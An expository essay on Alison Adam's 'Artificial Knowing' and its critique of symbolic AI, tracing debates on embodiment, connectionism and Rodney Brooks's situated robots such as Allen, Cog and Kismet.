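# Alison Adam on embodiment, situated robotics and artificial life in "Artificial Knowing"

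## Why Adam says symbolic AI leaves out the body

Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) examines how assumptions about gender enter the design of artificial intelligence. Adam was then a lecturer in computation at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology and had also worked as a systems analyst. Her main criticism is of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements or rules and reasons by manipulating them. She draws mainly on feminist epistemology, the study of how gender and social position affect who counts as a knower and what counts as knowledge. She argues that symbolic AI inherited from philosophy a picture of knowledge in which the knower has no particular identity and no body.

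The book's first two chapters cover feminist theory and the history of AI. Chapter 3 is about who does the knowing in AI systems, and chapter 4 is about what those systems know. Chapter 5, "Embodiment and situatedness", covers the body and artificial life, the study of life by building software or robots with lifelike behaviour. Roboticists use "situatedness" to mean acting directly on a present environment, while feminist theorists use it to mean knowing from a particular social position. The last chapter describes feminist AI projects.

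Adam had published parts of the case earlier, notably in "Embodying Knowledge" (*European Journal of Women's Studies*, 1995). Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle had asked whether AI could ever succeed. Adam thought that question was too narrow because it did not address whose knowledge the machines would include and whose they would leave out.

### "S knows that p"

Philosophers in the English-speaking tradition often write a claim to knowledge as "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a statement, as in "Anna knows that the kettle is hot". They then look for conditions that would justify any claim of that form, whoever S is. Adam took much of her criticism of the formula from Lorraine Code's 1993 essay *Taking Subjectivity into Account*. Code argued that the formula makes knowers interchangeable. It suits cases such as seeing an apple, a coin or an envelope, where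 it hardly matters who is looking, but philosophers treat those cases as the pattern for all other knowledge and rarely use knowing another person as an example.

Adam calls this picture of knowledge rationalist, and in *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge* (1995) she describes symbolic AI as resting on it. She uses the label loosely. Code was aiming mostly at positivists and empiricists, for whom knowledge begins in observation, and the ideal knower Adam describes is someone "perceiving the world through his senses with no dependence on others" (quoted in Valentina Mello Ferreira Pinto's student essay *Adam's view on AI and its specific problems*). Her target therefore includes not just Descartes's rationalism but any theory in which an interchangeable knower holds true statements, and in which body and circumstances make no difference.

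In *The Knowing Subject in AI* (1998), the book's third chapter, Adam criticizes the two letters separately. She objects that S hides who the knower is. Her chief example is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat founded in 1984 to give computers common sense. Its engineers were to enter, one by one, the facts that everybody supposedly knows. *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity* (Adam and Furnival, 2010), a 1995 paper that went online later, gives two examples of such knowledge: if I am in Manchester then my left foot is in Manchester, and a driver no more than five miles an hour over the limit is unlikely to get a ticket. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that this knowledge belonged to everyone, including waitresses and six-year-olds.

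But people disagree, so the engineers tagged minority views as "beliefs" and counted everything untagged as knowledge, under the heading "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022), a paper that revisits Adam's book, gives her reply on the speeding ticket, which is that if a driver's gender, age, race and type of car all affect the odds of getting one, speed alone does not determine them. The builders' fact is common sense for drivers like themselves, but not necessarily for others.

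S is easier to identify in Soar, Allen Newell's problem-solving program. Soar searches the possible states of a problem for one that matches its goal, using strategies that Newell and Herbert Simon drew from watching people solve problems. Keyes and Creel report from Adam's account that these people were young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who worked alone on rather unnatural tasks. Newell and Simon treated the students' identity as irrelevant and offered the result as a general theory of human problem solving.

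These are good criticisms, but symbolic AI could address them. Newell could have recruited other subjects, and Lenat could have hired other builders or stored rival views without ranking them. Adam's objection about p is much harder to address. The formula covers only propositional knowledge, or "knowing that", which people can state in sentences. It leaves out know-how, the skill a person shows in doing something. Adam holds that perhaps no language, natural or artificial, can ever fully capture know-how. If she is right, Lenat could not have solved the problem by adding entries, however many people he consulted.

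### From know-how to the body

Adam's argument starts from the claim that know-how depends on having a body. She adds that philosophers have ranked mind above body and have linked women with the body. She concludes that a theory of knowledge that leaves out the body also devalues the work and knowledge that societies assign to women. Each of these steps needs its own support, and some are better supported than others.

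Adam's example of know-how is a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA-laser, in the 1970s. Experienced laser physicists who had read all the published papers could not get one to work. They had to serve a short apprenticeship in a laboratory that already had a working laser, because its scientists knew things that they did not know they knew. The case shows that the written account left something out, but not that the missing part was bodily. The visitors used their hands in the laboratory, but they also spent time among people who had the skill, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Collins himself went on to emphasize the time spent with skilled people.

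Adam and Furnival say more directly that much of what people know comes from having a body as well as a brain and from growing up in a culture with similar people. Their example is the left foot in Manchester. Nobody learns that fact as a sentence; people know it from having feet and moving around. But the sentence is true, and a program that stores it can draw the right conclusion. The example therefore shows that Cyc and a person acquire the knowledge differently, not that Cyc lacks it. Riding a bicycle is a better example for Adam, because no set of sentences will keep a beginner upright.

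The claim that philosophy ranks mind above body is historical. According to Code, philosophers built their ideals of reason by excluding traits commonly associated with women and the lower classes, such as emotion, practicality and sensitivity. Adam's 1995 article also cites Genevieve Lloyd's *The Man of Reason*, a study of "male" and "female" in Western philosophy. Code acknowledges exceptions. Plato, Spinoza and Hume all connected reason with the passions, and neither Marxists nor pragmatists thought of knowledge as a disinterested pursuit. The claim is therefore limited to the mainstream of modern English-language philosophy, which is enough for Adam's purpose if symbolic AI comes from that tradition.

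An association of this kind reflects what philosophers wrote and the division of labour that went with it, not what women are like. Adam makes the same distinction. She doubts explanations that rest on an idealised femininity, and she describes know-how as common to all academic disciplines, so it can hardly belong to women by nature. Adam and Furnival likewise question the view that women see the world more accurately because they are oppressed. Keyes and Creel note that when Adam sketched a language program that would follow women's ways of repairing a conversation, she conceded that her model was white, middle-class and Anglo-American.

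The last step draws on the sociologist Hilary Rose, whose work Adam and Furnival use. Rose wanted a theory of knowledge that began from women's work caring for children and adults. She thought theories based on mind and reason make that work invisible. On another page of the same student project, *Expert Systems*, Pinto gives an example from Adam in which Soar could tackle a chess problem but would break down if asked how best to cook and also fetch the children from school.

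This step has two weaknesses. First, if leaving out the body devalues nursing, it devalues bricklaying and surgery just as much, so the special harm to women depends on who does which work, and that varies from place to place. Second, a system can leave something out without devaluing it, as a program that analyses chemical samples leaves out childcare. Adam needs the further premise that the builders presented their system as everything sensible people know. The premise holds for Cyc, since Lenat and Guha described it as a base of "consensus reality" and hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of buying a computer without it. It fails for a modest expert system, which applies rules within one narrow field, so her charge doesn't apply to it.

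A student critique, *Weaknesses on Adams analysis of AI*, objects instead that if AI must include women's knowledge, and that knowledge consists of skills that nobody can put into statements, then Adam has ruled out AI altogether. This misreads Adam, who wanted designers to stop treating part of knowledge as the whole. They could do that and still build useful systems. Adam and Furnival describe one that Furnival built, a prototype adviser on sex discrimination law, which retrieved past cases similar to the user's and left her to decide whether to go ahead. But by Pinto's account, Adam conceded that such feminist projects were "just as disembodied and unsituated" as conventional ones.

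### Three senses of embodiment

The word "body" changes meaning during this argument. Embodiment means that knowing depends on having a body, and a critic of AI might use the term in at least three senses.

On the most obvious reading, Adam's claim that know-how depends on bodies refers to physical bodies, with sensors and limbs. An engineer can build such a body, and Rodney Brooks's robots have one.

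The idea of the lived body comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the inside. Lemmen (1996), in *Embodiment for Non-Cartesians*, opens with a remark by the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whom Adam also cites in 1995, that the soul acts on the "phenomenal body" and not on the "objective" one. The objective body is the one an anatomist can measure, while the phenomenal body is the one a person has while reaching for a cup without thinking about her arm. The Philosopher's interview with Peter Wolfendale, *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction*, describes the lived body as our engagement with the world and a condition of being a subject at all. On one reading, which the interview raises as a question, no artificial substitute would then do, so better cameras and motors would not help.

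Rose's argument concerns the social body, which is gendered, dependent and cared for. So does Adam's use of the philosopher Annette Baier, who called human beings "second persons" because each becomes a self through years of depending on others. Keyes and Creel explain that Adam drew on Baier to criticise Soar. Newell and Simon built their picture of thinking on students in a laboratory who could not turn to anyone for help.

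Adam's premise about know-how depends only on a physical or lived body, but her conclusion about women's work depends on a social one. A robot could have excellent arms without having had a childhood or being expected to collect the children. Giving it limbs therefore answers the complaint that AI lacks a physical body, but not the complaints that it lacks a lived or social one.

### Dreyfus, Collins and Madeleine

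Dreyfus and Collins argued from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017 about whether know-how really requires a body. Dreyfus had published the paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" in 1967 and the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He held that nobody fully understands a practice without engaging in it. Collins (2007), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, quotes him as saying that a person may master the way surgeons talk but still not understand surgery unless she can tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which is appropriate.

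The best-known counterexample is Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and unable to walk from birth and could not manage simple tasks with her hands, yet she had become fluent in speech through long conversations with her carers. According to *Interactional Imogen* (Collins 2020), Lenat, the founder of Cyc, concluded from her case that a computer without a human-like body could become fluent too, and Collins took his side.

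Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He had never done their practical work, but he could pass as one of them in tests of conversation. He called this ability interactional expertise, which means understanding a practice by becoming fluent in its practitioners' language. The manager of a large scientific project needs it to make sound technical decisions about work he cannot do himself. The specialists under him need it too, since each does only one of the jobs. Collins explains the ability by arguing that a language belongs to a group. In his view, the group needs bodies to develop its practices and the words for them, but an individual can pick up the understanding by living among the speakers. Collins accepts that talk will not teach anyone to ride a bicycle.

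If conversation carries a good deal of practical understanding, then much of what looks like bodily knowledge does not require each knower to have the relevant body, which threatens Adam's first step. But this does very little to defend Cyc, because Madeleine learned by talking with people for years, not from facts typed in as statements. Collins notes that all parties to the dispute agree that intelligence needs tacit knowledge, which formal means cannot supply. Adam's objection to a base of statements therefore stands whichever of the two men is right, but her claim that the body is the missing ingredient depends on which one is.

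Evan Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, argued that Collins wrongly took Dreyfus to be criticising every possible form of AI. As Collins restates the argument in his reply in the same journal issue, Dreyfus's phenomenology supports a conclusion about symbolic AI, whose computers lack bodies, but it cannot show that machines of some future design would need them. Collins admitted that he had read Dreyfus more broadly, but answered that Dreyfus often wrote more broadly, and the title of the 1967 paper supports Collins on this. He also allowed that if Selinger was right, his own position was closer to Dreyfus's than he had thought. On Selinger's reading, Adam can use Dreyfus against Cyc and Soar, but she needs a new argument about the body for anything built on other principles.

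Selinger and J. Mix also charged that Collins, in his use of Madeleine's case, did not treat embodiment holistically enough. A woman who cannot use her hands or eyes still has a sense of up and down, of movement and of attachment to other people, and a desktop computer has none of these. Collins (2004) replied in *The trouble with Madeleine*, but by 2020 he had partly conceded the point. He called his support for Lenat "over-hasty" because Madeleine, unlike a computer, had a human brain, and human brains evolved along with human bodies. He still denied that an individual must practise a skill to understand it, and he left open whether a machine would need some minimal set of senses. He complained that none of his opponents had said how much of a body could be removed before understanding failed.

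Adam knew the disputants' work, and her 1995 references include Dreyfus, Collins and Lenat. Her sentence with Furnival about having a body and growing up among similar people takes the body from Dreyfus and the upbringing from Collins. But Adam and Furnival's paper does not discuss Madeleine or give a way to tell which of the two conditions matters.

Adam's own material still suggests a reply. Madeleine's carers talked with her and did for her what she could not do for herself. Her working body may have been physically minimal, but socially it was about as dependent and cared for as a body can be. The socialisation on which Collins relies reached her through the kind of work that Rose says theories of knowledge ignore. On this reply, a knower needs care more than she needs working limbs. Madeleine's case cannot settle whether the same is true of a machine.

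## Connectionism: networks that learn without a body

While Lenat's engineers were typing statements into Cyc, connectionists were modelling cognition with networks of simple units that contained no statements. A network acquires a skill as training changes the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its units. Walker (1992), in *A brief history of connectionism and its psychological implications*, names Donald Hebb and Frank Rosenblatt as pioneers but places most of the movement's growth in the ten years before he wrote. Symbolic AI therefore already had a well-known rival when Adam published *Artificial Knowing*.

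### Weights in place of rules

A connectionist unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The table shows a unit with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and a threshold of 1.

| Inputs that are on | Total with both weights at 0.6 | Output | Total with both weights at 1.1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
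| One | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |

With both weights at 0.6, the unit computes AND, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are on. Changing only the weights, to 1.1, makes it compute OR, since either input is then enough. Nobody has written a rule for AND or OR into the unit.

A simple procedure, of the kind Rosenblatt devised, can find such numbers from examples. A trainer gives the unit an input together with the correct answer, and the program then changes each weight by this amount:

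step size × (correct output − actual output) × input

Suppose both weights start at 0.6, the trainer wants the unit to compute OR, and the step size is 0.25. With only the first input on, the total is 0.6 and the unit outputs 0. The correct answer is 1, so the first weight rises by 0.25 to 0.85. The second weight stays the same because its input was 0. Another round raises the first weight to 1.1, and the unit now gives the right answer. Two rounds with only the second input on raise the second weight to 1.1 as well.

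A single unit with two inputs cannot output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, because each weight would have to be at least 1 while their sum was less than 1. A network with a middle layer of units can. Researchers usually train layered networks by backpropagation. This method starts from the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For this they use units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold.

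A large network stores all its memories in the same set of weights. The philosopher John Sutton (1999), in a review of Elizabeth Wilson's *Neural Geographies*, gives the example of remembering a phone number. While someone is recalling the number, a particular pattern of activity runs across many units. The rest of the time there is only a tendency to produce that pattern again, and the weights behind that tendency also lie behind every other memory. Memories therefore blend and interfere with one another, much as human memories do. An engineer can't look up a single memory in a network the way they could look up the entry about speeding tickets in Cyc.

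Connectionism seemed to answer the critics of symbolic AI. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, summarises Dreyfus's argument that thinking rests on skills that adapt to circumstances, so nobody can reduce it to formal rules for turning inputs into outputs. Connectionists did not need to write such rules. They could train a network to recognise handwriting even if nobody could say what makes a badly written 7 a 7. But once training ends, the weights still fix an output for every input. So connectionism meets Dreyfus's objection only if he was objecting to written rules, and not to treating thought as the conversion of inputs into outputs.

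### Adam's brief treatment

Adam seems to have said little about connectionism. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, another page of Pinto's student project at York University, she lists neural networks at the start of the book as one of six kinds of AI, but the kind that interests her is the expert system. Her main examples, Cyc and Soar, are both symbolic, and no chapter title mentions connectionism. Vendramin's *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?* quotes a 1995 article in which Adam complains of "a deletion of the subject in symbolic AI systems", which again leaves networks out.

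This is a pity, because her objections to "S knows that p" don't apply equally to a network. Her objection to p mostly doesn't apply, since a network is not a list of propositions, but her objection that S hides the knower still applies. The unit in the example learned OR because a trainer decided which answers were correct, and nothing in the finished weights shows who the trainer was.

### The body as an input and output device

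Lemmen, another critic, argued that connectionists treated the body as "no more than an input/output system for the mind-brain", just as symbolic AI had. In his view, both approaches assume that a theorist can explain thinking without considering the details of the thinker's body. Froese agrees, and quotes the philosopher Evan Thompson, who wrote that connectionists differed from their predecessors over "the nature of computation and representation". Connectionists replaced symbols with patterns of activity but still took cognition to be computation inside the head.

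Lemmen's discussion of colour suggests that this picture leaves out the body's role in learning to see. He cites research by Linda Smith in which young children sorted objects by overall resemblance rather than by a single quality such as colour. He suggests that a child comes to see colour as a separate quality by handling objects, looking at them from different positions and sorting them. Someone who trains a network on photographs usually supplies the colour of each point as numbers from the start. If Lemmen is right, the network is given something that a child has to use her body to learn. But Smith's finding does not show that handling things changes how children see. Lemmen adds that step himself, drawing on Merleau-Ponty.

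His criticism also applies more to what connectionists did than to networks themselves. Froese notes that later researchers who took the body seriously kept connectionism's interest in self-organising systems. A researcher can also put a network in a robot, where each movement changes the next input. This gives the network a physical body, but Lemmen would want more, because he holds that the lived body is itself a subject.

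### Wilson's case for connectionism

Wilson (1998) gave a more favourable feminist reading of connectionism in *Neural Geographies*, published the same year as Adam's book. Wilson combined connectionism with Freud's early neurology and Jacques Derrida's philosophy to rethink the usual divisions between the static and the changeable, the natural and the political, and the brain and culture.

According to Sutton, connectionist memory appealed to Wilson because it contains no fixed items in fixed places. Remembering something means rebuilding it. If brains work like this, biology is changeable from the start, and Wilson used this point against feminists who describe the biological body as rigid so that they can credit all change to culture. She also criticised psychologists who locate cognition only in the brain and leave the rest of the body to "brute, noncognitive mechanization". She and Lemmen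 therefore largely agree about the body, although she thinks much better of connectionism than he does.

Sutton liked the book but thought Wilson had confused two questions: whether each memory has its own place in a network, and whether different parts of the brain do different jobs, such as smelling and arithmetic. Memories could be spread out within each part even if the parts were specialised, so connectionism gives her no reason to doubt the specialisation. He also found that she hinted at a connectionist politics without working it out. That leaves open Adam's question about whose knowledge a system holds, since changing a network's weights can add a prejudice as easily as remove one, depending on the examples.

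### Know-how learned from text

The success of neural networks has since changed the evidence on whether learning needs a body. Guest and Martin, in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, trace much of the success of contemporary AI, and much of the discontent with it, to connectionism. The most capable systems are now large neural networks, and those that work with language learn mostly from text. They hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, though they have never had a body or gone through childhood.

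Adam thought that perhaps no language could fully capture know-how, and the networks are consistent with that. Nobody wrote out the skill of finding a bug in a program as a set of statements, and nobody can extract such a set from the weights. But she also thought that know-how depends on having a body, and the networks are evidence against this, at least for skills that people exercise in words and symbols. She can't treat those skills as a special case, because she described know-how as common to all academic disciplines.

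A discussion question in the Polanyi Society's *Tempering the AI Revolution* (2026) starts from the idea that a neural network "mirrors" tacit knowing. Michael Polanyi held that all knowing has elements that nobody has formalised. The word "mirrors" is cautious, since a network might match what a skilled person does without knowing anything in the way she does.

Someone defending Adam could also point out, correctly, that people with bodies wrote the text. But this defence places the bodies in the group, as Collins did, and gives up the claim that every knower needs one. A bolder defence would be that a system without a lived body doesn't really understand, however well it performs. No test of performance could refute that. Froese called the philosophical dispute a stalemate because each side starts from premises the other is free to reject, and he thought results from AI could help to break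 it. The results so far count against the claim that a system without a body could never do these things, but they don't refute the view that doing them is not understanding.

Riding a bicycle is another matter, since a robot that learns to balance needs a body, real or simulated, to practise with.

### Whose examples?

Adam also criticized AI systems for presenting a partial viewpoint as universal, a criticism that does not depend on embodiment. Keyes and Creel apply it to machine learning, in which programs find statistical patterns in data. Engineers no longer type in the facts, but people still choose the data, often taking whatever is free and plentiful, such as photographs from Flickr or text from Wikipedia. Keyes and Creel cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "business attire" returned only white men in suits.

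Keyes and Creel are wary of the obvious remedy, collecting data from more kinds of people, because technology companies used complaints about bias in facial recognition to justify adding more diverse faces to their surveillance systems. They prefer federated learning, in which the raw data stays on each person's device and only the results of training, or a reduced and anonymous version of the data, go to a central developer. The developer usually still decides what the system is for, so they favour multitask federated learning, in which participants can add their own goals. This approach might help with Adam's proposed language program, because conventional methods would require somebody to gather a huge store of women's speech in one place and control it.

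Keyes and Creel also want systems to show several perspectives at once. In one of their examples, a search for papers on climate change returns nine results from North America and Western Europe and one from Latin America. Rodrigo Ochigame's "divergent shuffle" reorders the results so that the top ten include two from each of five regions. Keyes and Creel would go further and train separate models on data that people have classified in different ways. The system could then pick one model's answer at random instead of averaging them, though this might make it less accurate on any one task.

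They admit that federated learning does not address how the data came to exist or whose knowledge society values. Somebody would also have to decide which regions or groups count as perspectives, which raises Adam's question again.

Keyes and Creel do not address embodiment. They come closest in discussing Baier's "second persons", but they conclude from this idea that designers should stop aiming for self-sufficient machines and keep people involved in decisions. They keep the part of Adam's argument that the success of neural networks has weakened least.

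Vendramin challenged ChatGPT in a similar way in December 2023. It replied that developers aim for models "as neutral and unbiased as possible". She objected that what counts as fair depends on context and negotiation, and that the developers are hardly unbiased themselves. One conversation is weak evidence about a system. She is also wrong that no AI can be more just than its creators, since people can train a system to a standard they often fail to meet. But her doubt about the word "neutral" does not depend on experimental evidence.

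Better performance would answer some of Adam's complaints. The odds of getting a speeding ticket are a matter of fact, and a network trained on good records could estimate them for each driver more accurately than Cyc's single rule. What business attire looks like is not a matter of fact in the same way, so somebody has to decide which answers are correct before a system can be tested on it. A language model can set out rival views if a user asks for them, whereas Cyc treated rival views equally only in fields its builders considered inexact, such as economics. If the user doesn't ask, the developers' choices of data and training largely determine which view the model gives.

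## Rodney Brooks's situated robots

Connectionists changed how computers processed information but usually did not give them bodies. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started with machines that had to cross a room without hitting anything. His approach, situated robotics, builds robots that act in the real world without a detailed central model of it. Adam credited this work with taking the body seriously but objected that the robots had no place in a society.

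### Doing without a central model

In earlier mobile robots, a program turned the sensor readings into a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then sent commands to the motors. Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, worked this way in rooms that its builders had furnished with large painted blocks. In an ordinary office, people can move the chairs while the program is still planning, which leaves its model out of date.

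Brooks set out his alternative in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". Jordanous (2020), looking back at that paper in *Intelligence without Representation*, writes that Brooks wanted to remove both explicit representations and engineered environments from his experiments. He replaced them with layers of simple reactive behaviour that operated independently of each other.

Brooks argued that programmers had been doing the difficult part themselves. When a programmer gives a system the statement that a person can sit on a chair, the programmer has already picked the chair out of a cluttered room, ignored its colour and the coat hanging on it, and decided that sitting is what matters. The program works only with the result. Adam makes a similar complaint about Cyc, whose builders also did the knowing before the machine started.

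Brooks also appealed to evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, whereas writing is only about five thousand years old. He inferred that moving around and sensing a changing world are the hard part, and that language and expert reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do those things. The dates are weak evidence, because evolution was not directed towards writing. Reasoning may well be the easier problem, since language networks learned to write essays and computer programs before any robot could tidy an ordinary kitchen. But the networks did not have to learn to move first, so their success does not support his view that language and reasoning build on movement.

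Adam also discusses Brooks's argument that human intelligence was "too complex and too little understood" for anyone to divide it correctly into pieces that a conventional AI program could represent. The student critique *Weaknesses on Adams analysis of AI* quotes this argument from page 145 of her book. Newell and Lenat had each assumed they knew what the parts were. Brooks thought it safer to build a whole creature that could do very little, test it among real furniture and people, and then add to it.

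### A robot in three layers

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture, because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the work of the layers below it. One of his first robots, Allen, used twelve sonar sensors to detect obstacles. Its control system ran on a separate computer connected by a cable. Each layer consisted of small programs that passed simple messages to one another, and no layer kept a map for the others to consult.

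The bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever caused it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. The layer adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction if the total is large enough. Another small program stops the robot when something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot stands still in an empty room until somebody walks up to it, then moves away.

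The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random heading, adds the pushes from the sonar, and sends the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. For example, if the random heading is north with a strength of 1, and a wall one metre to the east pushes west equally strongly, the robot goes north-west. If the wall is half a metre away, the push is four times as strong and the robot goes almost due west.

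The top layer makes the robot explore. It looks for a distant open place, blocks the random headings, and supplies a heading towards that place. The obstacle program keeps running, so the robot still moves aside for a person who steps into its path. The top layer then measures how far the robot has travelled and corrects the heading. If this layer fails, the robot goes back to wandering.

The exploring layer has a destination, so it must represent something. The title of Brooks's paper, "Intelligence without Representation", therefore overstates his case. He was mainly arguing against a single central model that every action had to pass through.

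The approach worked well for robots about as clever as insects, but it proved hard to extend. A later robot, Herbert, was supposed to collect empty drink cans from offices. By 1998 there was no record of it completing the job flawlessly, and no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Engineers found that the upper layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could require redesigning everything above it. Brooks had said that nobody knew how to divide intelligence into the right parts. His layers also divided it, by activity instead of by function, and he had no guarantee that this division was right for anything more complicated than an insect.

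### Adam's verdict

In *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen*, the German translation of a 2008 handbook chapter, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2019) cites Adam as finding in situated robotics a clear recognition that embodiment affects what we know. Adam understood Brooks to be asking whether thinking could be modelled separately from perception and movement, and she welcomed his answer that it could not. But given what engineers could build, she thought the result was an individual with a body in physical surroundings but without a social situation.

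Adam's criticisms of Soar and Cyc suggest what a social situation would involve. A person's body belongs to someone who has learned from her culture how close to stand to a stranger, has a history of depending on other people, and has a gender that affects what others expect of her. Allen also kept its distance from people, but only because its sonar detected them, as it would detect a filing cabinet.

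The criticism seems unfair when applied to Allen, because we wouldn't expect a robot comparable to a beetle to have a culture. It is a fairer criticism of Brooks's larger plan to reach human intelligence by adding layers to simple creatures. If people become people partly through years of care, as Baier argued, engineers may not be able to supply what that care provides by adding another layer.

In her first chapter, Adam also criticizes the culture of engineering, which she thinks lets AI researchers concentrate on building things and put aside hard questions about the nature of intelligence. She finds this attitude in both Cyc and Brooks's work. She calls it understandable, since too much philosophy might stop anyone from building a working system.

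The pairing is surprising because Brooks had rejected nearly everything Lenat was doing, but Brooks's own paper supports it. In a section denying any debt to German philosophy, he admits a resemblance to work inspired by Martin Heidegger but says that his own rests purely on engineering considerations. Yet he took a philosophical position when he denied that intelligence needs a central model. He set aside the question Adam cared about most, which was whose intelligence he was trying to build.

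### Cog and Kismet

Brooks's next project was Cog, a robot with a head, arms and torso about the size of a man's, which his group began building in 1993. Ekbia (2012), in *Cog*, lists four words its designers used to describe it: embodied, embedded, developing and integrated. "Integrated" meant that Cog would combine data from several senses. "Embedded" meant that it would be socialised, though Ekbia adds that this was true only in a very minor way.

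Feed's *Ecce Robo* (2000), a magazine column about a visit to the laboratory, gives Brooks's account of how the project changed. At first the team just wanted to train Cog's sensors and basic behaviours. They then found that learning was easier in stages, as it is for a baby, because the robot had fewer things to adjust at once.

The researchers got another idea from a filmed session in which Cynthia Breazeal, one of Brooks's doctoral students, moved a block and Cog followed it with its eyes and reached for it. When she moved the block again, Cog reached for it again and dropped it. The two seemed to be taking turns, though Brooks pointed out that "the robot has no turn-taking code in it".

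Brooks treated the turns as behaviour that had emerged from the encounter. A sceptic would say that Breazeal created them by waiting for the robot, as adults wait for infants. Brooks partly agreed, since he then described how mothers draw children into games slightly beyond their abilities. Baier's idea of second persons is similar. But a child eventually takes turns with people who don't wait for her, and a clip of one patient researcher can't show whether Cog would have done so.

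Cog learned to point at things it saw, and it could turn a crank. It never learned to talk, and the laboratory retired it in the early 2000s.

Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and ears like a donkey's, to explore the social side directly. It ran on fifteen computers, nine of them for vision, with programs based on models of early human development. She made it resemble an infant so that people would want to look after it. She hoped they would play the slow, repetitive games they play with babies, and that the robot would learn from them as children learn from their carers.

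Kismet is therefore a partial counterexample to Adam's verdict, which fits Allen perfectly. Around the time her book appeared, Brooks's laboratory was trying to give Kismet something like a childhood. In Breazeal's account, though, the learning was still only a hope, and Kismet was fixed to a workbench.

It is harder to say whether either robot had a lived body. Cog reached for blocks, as a factory arm can, but phenomenologists would ask whether Cog experienced reaching, which film of the robot cannot show. The social body is easier to judge, because it depends partly on how other people behave. Visitors did treat Kismet rather like an infant. But Kismet lacked what makes this treatment matter to an infant, who gets hungry, grows up and must eventually get along with people outside the family.

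### The human in the humanoid

Suchman was suspicious of the films. The laboratory's website showed Cog from the waist up, so it seemed to stand freely, and showed Kismet with Breazeal and a few selected visitors. Because anyone can replay a recording, it also suggests that the robot can always do what was filmed. The columnist had a similar experience. Breazeal didn't have the half hour she needed to start Kismet, so he saw it switched off, and he saw Cog's turn-taking on Brooks's laptop.

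Suchman (2011) compares humanoid robots with laboratory animals in *Subject Objects*, an article on the figure of the human that designers build into these machines. Biologists breed mice to be as alike as possible so that other laboratories can repeat their results, whereas roboticists present a humanoid as an individual. The comparison helps explain why Kismet looked more independent than it was. A name and a face draw attention to the robot and away from the people whose continuing work it depends on.

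Designers also choose what kind of person the robot resembles. Brooks told the *Feed* columnist that in an exchange of glances between a human and a robot "there is no master". But his example was showing a robot how to assemble a thousand pens, a problem that interested the laboratory's corporate sponsors, and a person who does such work on someone else's instructions is usually a subordinate. Ekbia likewise describes the household machine that Cog was supposed to become as a possible pet, baby, servant and companion.

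In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman discusses domestic service. Most paid domestic workers are women, many of them displaced and desperate for work. Promoters of smart machines, among whom she cites Brooks, suggest that robots could take over their jobs, but Suchman expects people to go on doing much of the work. Her prediction could be wrong, though it gives Adam's complaint a practical application. A roboticist who leaves social position out of the robot's body may also overlook the social position of the people the robot is supposed to replace.

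Two of Suchman's other objections are less convincing. She objects that roboticists value the body only for what it contributes to the mind, which is a fair description but hardly a fault in people who set out to study intelligence. She also objects that they assume a world which exists before any body perceives it, but the table leg did exist before Allen's sonar detected it. She is more convincing when she argues that robots tend to work only in worlds where their designers have anticipated what will matter. Allen could detect a table leg because someone had given it sonar, but it could not have detected a fire.

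### Having a body and being embodied

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) generalize that point in *Glamour muscles*, arguing that having a body does not make a robot embodied. An image classifier turns pictures into labels, and a robot turns sensor readings into movements. In both cases, engineers have decided what counts as an input and an output. A robot can choose where to look next, which may help it learn faster, but they argue that a program with enough recorded data could learn the same things without moving.

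Oren Etzioni made a practical version of this argument in *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks. He wrote that researchers could study complete agents in real environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. AI agents that write and run software have since proved Etzioni right. They act on the environment they are in and deal with its surprises, so they are situated in the roboticists' sense without having a physical body.

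For Beaulieu and Kriegman, a system is embodied only if it takes part in forming, maintaining and redesigning its own body, and has something to lose if it fails. A phone can warn its owner that the battery is low, but running out of power does it no harm. Their best example of an alternative is a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied more energy to the ones whose output changed usefully in response to sound. The threads became sensitive to vibration, although he had not designed any part of them as an ear.

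This standard is demanding, because a person can't give herself a new sense either, and a species normally takes many generations to evolve one. Unlike Allen, though, a person heals, eats and keeps herself out of fire.

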